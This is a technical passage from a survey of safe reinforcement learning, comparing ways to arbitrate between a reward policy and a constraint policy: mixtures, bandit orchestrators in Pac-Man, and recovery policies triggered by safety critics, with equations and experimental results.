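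Miryoosefi and colleagues use a similar loop for any constraint that requires average measurements to lie in a convex set. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds, down to a floor set by errors in training and measurement. In a simulated Mars rover task, their agent had to cross a grid while keeping the discounted probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. It met the limit after about 8,000 steps of experience and earned a reward similar to that of a Lagrangian method. Mixing therefore brought no clear advantage on the ordinary safety constraint, but it could also enforce a requirement to spread visits evenly over part of the grid, which the Lagrangian method couldn't express.

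These algorithms train new policies for the mixture, so their results don't apply to a designer who has only a finished π_R and a finished π_C. The agent must also store many policies. Le and colleagues suggest using the best single policy from the mixture in practice, but in the example this means either violating the constraint in 14% of episodes or giving up 8 points. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2024) avoids the extra policies by searching directly for the best deterministic policy within the budget.

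*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the two-policy setting. Its agent has a reliable baseline policy and is still learning a more ambitious one. Each episode must meet a minimum expected reward. Before each episode, the EpsMix algorithm makes a cautious estimate of each policy's value. If the ambitious policy's estimate meets the minimum, that policy acts. If only the baseline's does, the algorithm picks one of the two policies at random, with probabilities that make the weighted average of the estimates equal the minimum. If neither does, the baseline acts and gathers more data. The ambitious policy therefore becomes more likely to be chosen as the evidence improves. In small random environments with five states and three steps per episode, EpsMix converged to the optimal policy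 without breaking the constraint.

### Tossing the coin at every step

An arbiter that tosses the same coin at every step, instead of once per episode, can fail even when both policies always succeed. Suppose an agent has ten steps to leave a corridor with one exit ten steps to the left and another ten steps to the right. One policy always walks left and the other always walks right, so an agent that tosses a coin once to choose between them always reaches an exit. If the agent tosses a fair coin before every step, it reaches an exit only when all ten tosses agree, which happens with probability 2 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 1/512, or about 0.2%.

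Return and cost are therefore not generally linear in the mixing probability when the agent tosses a coin at every step. Beutler and Ross, whose own mixture tosses the coin at every step, call the assumption of linearity "tempting-but erroneous" in a footnote and add that mixing two equally good policies can give a worse result than either. Their theorem still holds because both policies in their mixture are optimal for the same penalised reward. Ortner, in *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes*, proves that mixing optimal policies at every step is harmless if the agent can reach every state from every other state under every policy. The corridor fails this condition because the policy that walks left never visits the right-hand side by itself, so its perfect record is no evidence that its choices there make sense. An arbiter that switches between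 π_R and π_C can face the same problem whenever one policy takes the agent somewhere the other would never have gone.

Combining policies within an episode can also do better than either policy alone. Ortner describes a system that alternates between two states, where one action always earns 1 and the other earns nothing. If one policy takes the good action only in the first state and the other only in the second, each averages 1/2. An arbiter that picks the right policy in each state averages 1. Ortner also proves that, under the same condition on reachability, if some state-by-state combination of two policies does worse than both, then another combination does better than both. The theorem doesn't identify the better combination, and two policies that disagree in n states have 2ⁿ combinations.

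A per-step arbiter can reproduce the averages of the per-episode coin if its probabilities depend on the state. *Active Exploration via Experiment Design in Markov Chains* (2022) notes that a single policy can summarise a mixture. For two policies, the arbiter should select π_R in state s with probability

p·d_R(s) / (p·d_R(s) + (1 − p)·d_C(s)),

where d_R(s) and d_C(s) are the expected discounted numbers of visits to s under each policy. At the start of the corridor this gives one half for a fair coin. After one step to the left it gives the left-walking policy a probability of 1, since only that policy ever reaches this position.

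Li and colleagues' other algorithm, StepMix, avoids the problem by considering policies that follow the baseline for the first h steps and the ambitious policy afterwards. It finds the smallest h that passes the cautious test, then flips a weighted coin to choose between that policy and the one that switches a step earlier. Because these two policies differ at only one step, the expected reward is linear in the coin's probability, so the algorithm can calculate the right probability directly.

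### A safe average can include a dangerous episode

The coin between π_R and π_C meets its 10% budget because 21% of episodes run at a 40% risk and the rest at 2%. About 84% of all violations happen in the episodes run by π_R. In the extreme case where π_R always violates the constraint and π_C never does, a coin with p = 0.1 still meets the budget exactly. But the one episode in ten that π_R runs is then certain to contain a violation, and the arbiter has the information to predict it before the first step.

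Whether this is acceptable depends on who bears the harm. If the harm is wear on a machine, only the total matters, so averaging is reasonable. If each episode is a journey with a different passenger, the safe journeys don't protect a passenger whose journey is assigned to π_R. Li and colleagues acknowledge that EpsMix has this weakness, since the policy selected for an episode may have an expected return below the required minimum even though the average over the coin toss meets it.

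Limiting the probability of a bad episode doesn't remove the problem. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, study constraints of the form

P(Σ γᵗ cₜ ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ,

which require the total cost of an episode to stay within d with probability at least 1 − δ. This is stricter than a limit on the average in one useful way. With d = 1 and δ = 0.1, and ignoring discounting, it rules out the Pac-Man policy that meets an average budget by eating four ghosts in every eighth game. But it permits the same behaviour in every tenth game. It also permits the coin that picks a certain violator 10% of the time, because the probability includes the coin toss.

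Constraints on averages also conflict with Bellman's principle of optimality, a basic property of ordinary decision problems, which says that the rest of an optimal plan is still optimal from whatever state the agent has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that a constraint on expected frequencies can have a unique optimal policy that violates this principle, whereas constraints on each actual run do not cause this problem. Choosing the policy by coin flip creates a similar inconsistency. Once the coin has picked π_R, the agent is following a policy with a 40% risk, which the 10% budget would rule out if it were applied afresh at that point.

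A designer can require the limit to hold after the coin toss as well as before it. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2023) imposes the constraint again at every history the agent can reach, and proves that a mixture is then admissible only if every policy in it is admissible. Some deterministic policy is therefore optimal, so the coin is unnecessary. In the worked example, the 10% limit now applies to whichever policy the coin selects, which excludes both π_R and B. The best return falls from 88 points to the 80 that A earns. With only π_R and π_C available, it falls from 68 to 60, because π_C must then run every episode.

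## A bandit that learns which policy should act at each step

Noothigattu and colleagues built an arbiter that learns from experience which policy to put in charge before each move, based on the current state of the game. A coin tossed before the episode can't take that state into account. Pac-Man suits this approach because the agent can break the constraint only during the short periods when ghosts are edible, or "scared". An arbiter that recognises these periods can leave π_R in control at all other times.

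### Contextual bandits and Thompson sampling

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between a few options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so it has to divide its choices between the arm that has paid best so far and the arms it knows less about. In a contextual bandit, the learner first sees a list of numbers c that describes the situation, and the best arm can change with the context. The usual assumption is that the expected reward of arm k is a weighted sum of these numbers,

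E[r_k | c] = μ_k·c,

where the learner has to estimate the weights μ_k.

Thompson sampling, a method from 1933, explores more when the weights are more uncertain. The learner keeps a probability distribution over each arm's weights. In every round it draws one random set of weights per arm and plays the arm whose drawn weights predict the highest reward. Suppose that in the current context it estimates the reward of π_C at 300 with a standard deviation of 20, and that of π_R at 280 with a standard deviation of 30. The learner then plays π_R about 29% of the time, even though its estimated reward is lower. As the estimates become more precise, it plays the worse arm less often.

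*Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits with Linear Payoffs* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) proves a bound on the method's regret, which is the total shortfall compared with playing the best arm in every round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, regret over T rounds grows no faster than d^(3/2)·√T, where d is the number of entries in the context. The average shortfall per round therefore falls towards zero as T grows.

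The proof allows an adversary to choose each context after seeing the learner's earlier choices, so it can cover a game in which the agent's moves determine what it sees next. But the comparison includes only the contexts that came up, so an arm that gives slightly more reward now still counts as the right choice even if it leads to a much worse situation later. A bandit that selects policies in a game therefore needs a reward that accounts for the later effects of each choice.

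### The algorithm step by step

The orchestrator of Noothigattu and colleagues treats π_C as arm 0 and π_R as arm 1, and neither policy changes while it learns. In Pac-Man the context has two entries, a constant 1 and the distance to the nearest scared ghost. For each arm, the orchestrator stores a matrix B_k, a vector f_k and an estimate μ̂_k of the weights. B_k starts as the identity matrix and the other two start at zero. The orchestrator then repeats six steps for every move:

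1. It draws weights μ̃_k for each arm from a normal distribution with mean μ̂_k and covariance v²B_k⁻¹. The constant v controls how much it explores.
2. It picks the arm with the larger value of c·μ̃_k.
3. It plays the action that the chosen policy selects in the current state.
4. It observes the next state s′ and two rewards: r_R from the game, and r_C from the reward function inferred from the demonstrations.
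5. It combines them into one training signal, λ(r_C + γV_C(s′)) + (1 − λ)(r_R + γV_R(s′)).
6. For the chosen arm only, it adds c·cᵀ to B_k and c times the signal to f_k, then sets μ̂_k = B_k⁻¹f_k.

The last step is ordinary least-squares regression with a slight pull towards zero. If the context were only the constant 1, an arm with nine plays and an average signal of 50 would have B = 10 and f = 450. The estimate would be 45, with a standard deviation of v/√10.

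This bandit differs from an ordinary one mainly in its training signal, which includes two value terms. V_R(s′) is the expected game reward from following π_R from the next state onwards, and V_C(s′) is the expected constraint reward from following π_C. Without these terms, the signal would not favour moving onto a capsule, because the capsule itself earns nothing. Each term assumes that its policy stays in control from then on, which is wrong whenever the orchestrator switches policies.

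If a_k is the action that policy k selects in state s, the expected signal for choosing that policy is

λQ_C(s, a_k) + (1 − λ)Q_R(s, a_k).

A designer who trained both policies by Q-learning already has these two Q-functions. They could calculate the sum for each candidate action and pick the action with the larger sum, without training a bandit. The bandit's contribution is to compress this comparison into two weights per policy, which a person can read.

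This compression requires some violations. The bandit learns that π_R does badly near scared ghosts by letting π_R act near them, so the agent eats some ghosts during training. The regret bound limits these mistakes, but it allows their total to keep growing indefinitely, at a falling rate. The bound also assumes that the expected signal is a linear function of the context, which is doubtful here because the agent can eat a ghost only when it is very close. These problems are harmless in an arcade game but would matter for a robot whose violations break things.

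### What the orchestrator learned

The researchers wanted human demonstrations but used synthetic ones. They took the policy trained with the extra penalty of 1,000 points per ghost, replaced 3% of its moves with random ones to imitate human error, and recorded 100 games. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer weights for four events: eating a dot, winning, eating a ghost and losing. They rescaled these weights to roughly match the total size of the game's own rewards, whose absolute values add up to 1,210. The table shows the weights rescaled to match that total exactly, along with the immediate reward that the orchestrator receives for each event at two settings of λ.

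| Event | Game reward | Learned constraint reward | Combined, λ = 0.1 | Combined, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eating a dot | 10 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Winning | 500 | 53 | 455 | 321 |
| Eating a ghost | 200 | −930 | 87 | −252 |
| Losing | −500 | −225 | −472 | −390 |

Over 100 games, π_R averaged 1,675.86 points, with a high of 2,144, and π_C averaged 1,268.52. For each value of λ, the researchers trained an orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on 100 more. The agent ate many ghosts at values up to 0.215 and almost none above 0.22.

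For moderate values above this jump, the orchestrator learned to use π_R until the character eats a capsule, π_C while any ghost is scared, and π_R again once the effect wears off. This is close to ideal for this game, since π_R can pursue points freely when there is no constraint to violate.

However, the orchestrator could learn few other patterns from a two-number context. The predicted value of each policy is a straight line in the distance to the nearest scared ghost, and two different lines cross at most once. The orchestrator can therefore only use one policy throughout or switch at a single distance. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they restricted the context to demonstrate this behaviour. The experiment shows that a bandit can find a good rule among a handful of candidates, but it is much weaker evidence that a bandit would find one among thousands.

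The rule also has the gap that Neufeld and colleagues found in their written norm. If the character reaches a capsule and a ghost at the same moment, π_R is still in control. Adding the distances to capsules and to dangerous ghosts to the context might let the bandit switch earlier, but the linear prediction would still be a poor fit for a hazard that depends on both distances being small.

The researchers do not discuss whether the orchestrated agent scores higher than π_C alone, although a higher score is the main practical reason to add π_R.

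### Why behaviour jumps at one value of λ

Most of the jump can be explained by looking at a single move. Suppose π_R would eat a ghost now and π_C would make a neutral move instead. Eating the ghost has a positive combined reward if

200(1 − λ) − 930λ > 0,

which means λ < 200/1,130 ≈ 0.18. The observed jump is at a slightly higher value, between 0.215 and 0.22. Dividing the combined reward by 1 − λ shows how large the difference is in game points. The effective penalty per ghost is 930λ/(1 − λ), so the agent stopped eating ghosts when this penalty reached about 255 to 262 points, not 200.

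The estimate leaves out the values of the next states. The full comparison uses two differences between Q-values. Let G be the game reward lost by taking π_C's action instead of π_R's, and let L be the constraint reward lost by taking π_R's action instead of π_C's:

G = Q_R(s, a_R) − Q_R(s, a_C)

L = Q_C(s, a_C) − Q_C(s, a_R).

The policies tie at λ* = G/(G + L). Both G and L include the expected effects of later moves under each policy, such as chasing the next ghost. The bandit also averages over all states with the same distance to a ghost, including many in which the agent can't eat a ghost on the next move. Errors in the learned Q-values could also shift the jump.

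The estimate also assumes that the action π_C would choose instead earns nothing. If that action would eat a dot, the threshold falls to about 0.17, which widens the gap between the estimate and the published result. The published results do not show which of the other factors explains the gap, but 0.18 is close enough to suggest that the basic account is right.

The change is sudden because the orchestrator selects a policy instead of adjusting one. As λ rises, the advantage of π_R over π_C in a given context falls smoothly, but the orchestrator switches policies only when that advantage passes zero. Every ghost is worth the same 200 points and carries the same penalty, so the switch happens at about the same λ for all of them. If some ghosts were worth 100 points and others 800, the one-step thresholds would be about 0.10 and 0.46, and the agent would give up the 100-point ghosts long before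 the 800-point ones.

The same jump occurred in the previous section's worked example, where one policy was best below the critical penalty and another was best above it. Adjusting λ is therefore a poor way to make fine changes in behaviour. A designer who would accept one ghost per game may find no value of λ that produces this result, although choosing at random between two orchestrators, one trained on each side of the jump, could.

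The value of λ at the jump has no meaning outside this experiment either, because it depends on how the designer rescales the learned reward. If the researchers had rescaled it so that a dot was worth 10 points, as in the game, the ghost penalty would have been about 3,400 and the one-step threshold about 0.06. The demonstrations do not determine the right scale. When the demonstrating policy was trained, eating a ghost cost a net 800 points and winning earned 500, but in the learned reward a ghost costs almost 18 times as much as winning earns. Both reward functions produce an agent that plays the game and avoids ghosts, so the demonstrations are compatible with very different trade-offs. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* suggests learning λ from demonstrations, which would remove the need to guess it but would leave the same ambiguity.

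Linear weights remain common in newer orchestrators. In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty*, Antony Oliver, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a bandit to assign each incoming task to one of several AI models or other agents. The bandit scores each agent by its expected reward minus λ times an alignment cost, which measures how far the agent's outputs are from a desired distribution. They prove that regret grows in proportion to √T. They also prove that the better-aligned of two agents with equal rewards scores higher, which follows directly from the formula. When the rewards differ, the preferred agent changes abruptly at one value of λ, as in Pac-Man.

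The alternative is to give the bandit a safety limit instead of a weight. *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling* (2025) does this for problems without a context. For problems with a context, earlier work assumed that the learner knows one action that is very safe in every context. The paper describes a known safe policy as a more natural assumption, and π_C is meant to be roughly that. But the policy's margin of safety changes with the context, so the learner does not know how far it can move away from the policy's choice. The paper calls this an important open problem. A bandit over π_R and π_C that respects a hard limit from its first step would need some solution to it.

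### How much an observer can see

The researchers kept two separate policies to make the agent interpretable. Their orchestrator is easy to interpret because its learned rule fits in a sentence and an observer can check at any moment whether the agent is following it. If the agent ate a ghost, an observer could tell from the log whether the orchestrator had wrongly kept using π_R or π_C had chosen the wrong action. These faults need different fixes, and the log of a single merged policy would not distinguish them.

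The label doesn't explain why the selected policy takes a particular action, and sometimes it is uninformative. In a corridor full of dots with no ghost nearby, both policies will probably eat the next dot, so it makes no difference which one is selected. The rule is also simple partly because the context has only two numbers. With 50 features, an observer could still see which policy was acting, but the reason for the selection would be a sum of 50 terms.

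Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. They argue that classifying behaviour as moral requires a separate reward function that represents morality. The reward behind π_C mixes game rewards with penalties for eating ghosts, so they see no principled basis for calling its behaviour moral. The table supports their description of the reward. When π_C runs from a dangerous ghost, it is avoiding a loss in the game, so an observer would be wrong to read "π_C is acting" as "the ethical rule is acting".

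The objection is less serious if the aim is only to prevent violations. The researchers can count eaten ghosts without defining morality, and π_C can play the game only because its reward includes dots and winning. A designer who wants to keep the learned penalty separate from the task reward could use the method of Glazier and colleagues.

Interpretability would matter less if merging the two aims earlier gave much better behaviour. Noothigattu and colleagues did not test this, but *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) offers some indirect evidence. In that paper, a single agent learns one Q-function for the game and another for violations, then chooses actions by their weighted sum. It was tested on a much smaller Pac-Man game, a 5 × 3 grid with one ghost and a maximum score of 599 without eating the ghost. The table gives averages over 1,000 test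 games. The supervisor is the logical filter that removes forbidden actions.

| Agent | Games won | Score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Reward only, with supervisor | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Both aims | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Both aims, with supervisor | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

Learning both aims together barely lowered the score and removed about five sixths of the violations, but did not come close to eliminating them. In the second row, adding the filter to an agent trained only on reward eliminated violations but also nearly all of its score. The same filter slightly improved the agent that had learned both aims. Neufeld explains the difference with the example of a car that drives up to a private road, learns only there that it may not enter, and has to turn back, when it could have planned a legal route from the start.

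An orchestrator that lets π_R act until the character eats a capsule has a similar weakness, since π_R still makes detours to capsules. The damage should be smaller, because π_C can play the game once it takes over. The figures are not comparable with those of the orchestrator, whose maze is far larger, so it is still unclear which stage is best, even for Pac-Man.

### Orchestrating expert policies with a guarantee

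Newer work replaces the bandit with methods that account for what happens after each switch. *Online Matching via Reinforcement Learning* (Mignacco, Jonckheere and Stoltz, 2025) combines a fixed set of K expert policies by learning a probability q(k|s) of selecting expert k in each state s. It compares the result with the best possible choice of these probabilities. The same researchers' earlier paper, *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023), points out that this is a more demanding standard than the best single expert.

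Their algorithm relies on the advantage A(s, k). This is the return from letting expert k choose one action and then continuing with the current mixture, minus the return from following the mixture throughout. One version sets

q(k|s) ∝ exp(η × the sum of past estimates of A(s, k)),

where η controls the speed of learning. An expert gains probability in the states where its choices have helped the agent as it actually behaves. The training signal in Pac-Man instead counts future constraint reward as if π_C would keep control and future game reward as if π_R would, whichever policy the bandit selected. Neither assumption fits an agent that switches, so the signal can misjudge what an action leads to.

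With rewards between 0 and 1, the main theorem says that after T updates the average shortfall from the best mixture is at most

ε/(1 − γ) + √(T ln K)/((1 − γ)²T),

where ε is the largest systematic error in the estimated advantages. The second term shrinks to zero as T grows, but the first doesn't. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 per decision could cost one point out of a possible 100. The guarantee is also very loose. For two experts, it takes about 69 million updates to bring the second term down to one point.

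A further result shows that temporal-difference learning, a standard way of estimating Q-values, removes the systematic error at a geometric rate, but the rate depends on how often the agent visits its rarest combination of state and expert. With a learning rate of 0.1 and γ of 0.99, the bound on the error takes about 700,000 steps to halve if that combination makes up 0.1% of experience. This is a safety concern because a well-behaved agent rarely visits dangerous states and so has the least data about which policy should act there.

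The researchers tested the method on simulated matching problems, including a model of organ exchange with patients of different blood groups and levels of urgency. With two experts, one favouring the longest queue and the other the largest immediate payoff, the learned combination did better than either. With three experts, it quickly matched the best expert's performance, while methods that learned directly over all 27 actions stopped improving at a lower level. So orchestration can learn efficiently even when it does not beat the best expert.

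Results from a smaller matching problem give observers reason to be cautious when explaining why the agent switches between experts. Under three versions of the update rule, the longest-queue expert controlled 36%, 23% and 32% of the states, while an expert that matched at random controlled between 29% and 38%. Random matching is unlikely to be the best strategy in a third of all states. It is more likely that the choice of expert made little difference in many states and that the learning process assigned those states almost arbitrarily.

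All the experts in these tests share the same reward, and the theorem includes no separate constraint. A designer could apply the theorem to π_R and π_C by using (1 − λ)r_R + λr_C as the reward. The guarantee would then cover the best mixture of the two policies for that weighted sum, but that mixture could still change abruptly with λ.

*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues, 2026) measures how much return a selector can lose by ignoring the effects of switching. Two pursuers hunt an evader on a 25 × 25 grid, using nine policies that each specialise in a different type of evader. One selector guesses the evader's type at each step and runs the matching specialist. Another learns by reinforcement learning which policy leads to the highest return. The learned selector earned 11.2% more than the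 best version of the type-guessing selector, and it often chose a policy that did not match the evader's true type.

Wrong guesses explain only part of the difference. In another test, the researchers let the guessing selector play for a while, then revealed the evader's type and ran the correct specialist for the rest of the game. The later they revealed the type, the worse the result, and after a long enough delay it was worse than the learned selector's. Each specialist had trained from the start of the game, so it could be poor at continuing from positions that other policies had created. The same could happen to π_C when it takes over from π_R with a scared ghost already next to the character. Training π_C from such positions would help, as would training the selector on total return. Kalanther and colleagues note that their learned selector is harder to train. It is also a neural network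 with a memory of the whole game, so an observer can see which policy it selects but no longer has a one-sentence rule that explains why.

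## Handing control to a recovery policy when predicted risk is high

The Pac-Man orchestrator learned from its own violations, which is often too risky for a robot. Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al.) does much of this learning before the task begins, by training the agent on recorded violations. After that, π_R acts only while a safety critic predicts low risk, and a recovery policy acts otherwise.

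### The safety critic

The recordings have to show how the agent comes to violate a constraint, but they don't have to show it doing the task. The maze dataset came from placing the agent at random positions and steering it into the nearest wall. It had 10,000 transitions, 1,163 of which contained a collision.

The critic estimates the discounted probability of a future violation. It learns from the equation

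Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c)·γ_risk·E[Q_risk(s′, a′)],

where c is 1 if state s violates the constraint and 0 otherwise, s′ is the next state, and a′ is the agent's action there. The factor (1 − c) stops the calculation at the first violation, which ends the episode. Training spreads the risk backwards through the recordings: a collision has a value of 1, the move that caused it γ_risk, the move before that γ_risk², and so on.

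The critic's output is a discounted probability of violation, so a violation counts for less the further away it is. For one version of a block-lifting task, Thananjeyan and colleagues used γ_risk = 0.75 and a threshold ε of 0.25. An action that leads to a certain violation four steps later scores 0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32 and triggers the recovery policy, but if the violation is five steps away, the action scores 0.24 and the agent goes ahead. The agent also goes ahead with an action that has a 30% chance of causing a violation on the next step and no risk afterwards, since that scores 0.225. The discount and threshold together therefore determine both how early the recovery policy takes over and how much risk the agent accepts. Across the tasks, the chosen values give two to eight steps' warning of a certain violation.

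The recovery policy trains on the same recordings to minimise the risk the critic predicts. In the model-free version, a neural network learns to output the action with the lowest predicted risk. In the model-based version, the agent learns to predict how its surroundings respond to its actions. At every step, it compares many short sequences of actions and takes the first action of the sequence with the lowest predicted risk.

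### One step in numbers

Suppose a gripper has to lift a red block out of a group without toppling the others, and the settings are the ones above.

1. π_R proposes reaching straight for the block.
2. The critic gives this action a value of 0.41, which is above 0.25.
3. The recovery policy acts instead and backs the gripper away, an action with a value of 0.12.
4. Nothing topples, and the agent's next action has a value of 0.08. The training target for backing away is therefore 0 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.06, and the critic's estimate moves from 0.12 towards 0.06.
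5. If that next action is π_R's proposal, it passes the test and π_R is back in control.

The threshold test applies only to π_R's proposal. If backing away had a predicted risk of 0.60 because another block stood behind the gripper, the agent would still have backed away, even though reaching forward had a lower predicted risk. The critic also estimates risk as if the executed policy continued afterwards, whereas Goodall and Belardinelli calculate it as if the safe policy took over from the next step.

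### Which action should the reward policy learn from?

In the example, π_R proposed reaching forward, but the gripper moved back and the agent received a reward of −1, as it does on every step until the block is up. Thananjeyan and colleagues store this step for π_R as if reaching forward had moved the gripper back. The critic and the recovery policy learn from the action the agent took.

The false label teaches π_R that proposing to reach forward uses up a step and gets it no closer to the block. If π_R learned only from executed actions, it would update its estimate for backing away but not for reaching forward. An overly high estimate for reaching forward could then persist indefinitely, and π_R would keep proposing the same overridden move. In an experiment without the relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

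Later work does not always follow this rule. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises learning from the executed action as well as the proposed one. Shithil and Liu train their reward policy on executed actions, and their robot still plugged in the USB connector in 83% of its final tests. It may have succeeded because the reward policy also kept training on 50 recorded successes, which gave it good alternatives to the blocked moves. They report no comparison with relabelling.

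When π_R is trained on executed actions, it learns what each action does in the world. With relabelling, it learns what follows when it proposes an action to this particular arbiter, so it may never learn what a blocked action would have done. This matters if someone later runs π_R without the arbiter.

The choice also depends on the learning algorithm. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) accepts relabelling for algorithms that learn Q-values from stored experience, as Recovery RL does, but argues that it biases on-policy algorithms, which improve a policy using only its own latest behaviour. This claim seems too strong when the handover depends on the state alone, as it does in the paper's experiments. The discarded proposal then does not affect what happens next, so on average it should not push the policy in any direction, though it does add noise, which can slow learning.

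### How well it worked

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks with ten random seeds each. Four were navigation tasks, including a maze that the agent saw only through camera images. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of these a second arm moved in and out of the workspace.

They compared it with five methods that train a single policy on both aims. One subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward for each violation. The other four use the same pretrained critic as Recovery RL:

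- the Lagrangian method
- SQRL, which adds a filter that rejects proposed actions above the threshold and draws new ones
- a version of the Lagrangian method whose penalty shrinks to zero during training
- a method that subtracts the predicted risk from the reward

Sharing the critic makes the comparison with these four informative, because the methods differ mainly in how they use its predictions.

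The main measure was (successes + 1)/(violations + 1), counted over the whole of online training. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times as high as the next best method. This ratio is very sensitive when violations are rare. An agent with 199 successes and no violations scores 200, while one with 199 successes and nine violations scores 20, so a small difference in violations can produce a large advantage. Recovery RL's success rate was similar to or higher than that of the next best method on every task except the one with the moving arm, so its high ratios did not come from avoiding the task.

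Two details of the comparison favour Recovery RL. The researchers tuned γ_risk and ε for their own method and used the same values for the others, although they tuned the other methods' penalties heavily. The measure also excludes violations in the recordings, which favours every method that uses the recordings over the fixed penalty, which doesn't. For the first block task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded transitions contained a violation.

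The physical test used a da Vinci research robot, a surgical system with delicate arms. Using images from an overhead camera, the robot had to bring its tip to within 2 mm of a target without touching any obstacles. Recovery RL's ratio was about three times that of the next best method. However, the test compared it only with an unconstrained agent and the Lagrangian method, with three runs each, so this is much weaker evidence than the simulations.

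Model-free recovery did much worse than model-based recovery on the two block tasks. The researchers suspect that planning makes up for errors in the critic. This is plausible because the planner adds up the predicted risk over 15 steps, so a single wrong value matters less.

Further tests on the first block task show that most of the benefit comes from pretraining. Performance fell sharply without it, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were pretrained and then frozen. The agent performed well with as few as 1,000 recorded transitions and significantly worse with fewer. If violations were as frequent as in the full dataset, only about 18 of those 1,000 transitions would be violations. Recovery RL kept violations fairly low over a range of risk thresholds, while the penalty methods were more sensitive to the size of the penalty.

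The researchers also measured the share of violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already acting, shown in the table.

| Task | Model-free recovery | Model-based recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Block lifting | 95% | 98% |
| Block lifting with a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
| Surgical robot | 0% | not tested |

In both mazes and the first block task, most violations happened after the critic had predicted the danger but the recovery policy failed to prevent them. On the surgical robot, every violation happened after the critic failed to predict the danger. The recovery policy was never in control at the time, so a better one would have made no difference.

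### When the critic misses the danger

A critic is least reliable in situations that its training data barely cover. Shithil and Liu measured reliability by averaging the share of unsafe trajectories that a critic flags and the share of safe ones that it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5. On the USB task, a conventional critic scored 0.70 under familiar conditions and 0.58 after they changed the cable layout and added distracting objects. On a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg, it scored only 0.52 even under familiar conditions.

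Their remedy is to hand over control when the critic predicts high risk or when it has too little evidence for its prediction. The network outputs an estimate of the risk and three further numbers, ν, α and β. These give the variance of the estimate (on a log-odds scale) as

β / (ν(α − 1)).

Here ν measures the amount of evidence. With α = 3 and β = 1, the variance is 0.25 if ν = 2 and 1 if ν = 0.5. The threshold for the USB task was 0.45, so the recovery policy would take over when ν = 0.5 even if the predicted risk were low. Training penalises strong evidence for a wrong estimate, which discourages false confidence.

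With this rule, the robot averaged 15 unsafe events in three hours of training, compared with 35 with a conventional critic and the same recovery policy. Unsafe events fell by 30% on a simulated block task and 13% on the nut task. Almost all of the improvement came from the uncertainty test. Without it, the new critic led to 32 unsafe events on the robot and slightly more than with the conventional critic on both simulated tasks. The full method flagged only 57% of unsafe USB trajectories under the changed conditions. An uncertainty trigger can also keep an agent out of unfamiliar places that are safe.

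A critic can also go out of date when the robot changes. If a joint loses power, the robot still has to avoid the same falls, but different actions now lead to them. *MESA* (Luo, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) trained a critic on recordings from several versions of an environment, searching for starting weights that could adapt to a new version after a few training steps on a small dataset. It then ran Recovery RL with the adapted critic. In five simulated domains with five seeds each, this reduced violations by up to half.

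The advantage was clearest for running robots with a disabled joint. In the navigation tasks, pooling all the recordings worked almost as well. One running robot needed about 10,000 transitions from its new environment, and its results got worse with 5,000. The critic first estimates risk for the policies that produced the recordings, so it initially overestimates the agent's risk, which is safer than underestimating it. The overestimate shrinks as the agent gains experience.

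### When the handover comes too late

The shares in the table don't show whether the recovery policy was poor or the warning came too late, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count both as failures of recovery. They find the high shares encouraging, since an agent that predicts a violation could call a human supervisor instead. But if a robot acts ten times a second, a warning four steps ahead gives the supervisor 0.4 seconds to respond.

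The arbiter needs an estimate of whether the recovery policy would still succeed from the current state. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *SAC-Loco*, train a critic to make this estimate for a four-legged robot that yields to pushes. They run the robot's normal policy in simulation under random pushes and save the states from the last 150 steps before each fall. They train the recovery policy from these states, then run it from each one again and record whether it keeps the robot upright. The critic learns to predict this outcome, and the robot switches to the recovery policy when the prediction falls below a threshold. A weaker recovery policy fails from more of the saved states, so the critic learns to predict failure sooner and the robot switches earlier.

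Another experiment suggests that a critic based on a good recovery policy is not always the best trigger. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* first trains a critic for an agent that moves at random, then a recovery policy that minimises this critic's output, and finally the task policy. In a robot navigation task, using the random agent's critic as the trigger gave more reward and fewer violations than using the distance to the nearest obstacle, which in turn did better than using the critic of a trained recovery policy.

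Their maps show the random agent's risk declining evenly with distance from an obstacle. A likely explanation for the result is that an agent moving at random is in danger well before it reaches an obstacle, so its critic gives an early warning. A skilled recovery policy is in danger only at the last moment, so its critic, even if accurate, leaves little margin for error.

### When the two policies undo each other's work

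Suppose a robot's target lies directly behind an obstacle. π_R drives the robot towards the target until the predicted risk crosses the threshold, and the recovery policy then backs it away. This lowers the risk, so π_R takes over and drives it forward again. *Learning to Recover for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls this the "adversarial phenomenon" and reports that robots got stuck this way even after training had converged. Counting violations doesn't reveal the problem, because a robot stuck in this loop doesn't hit anything.

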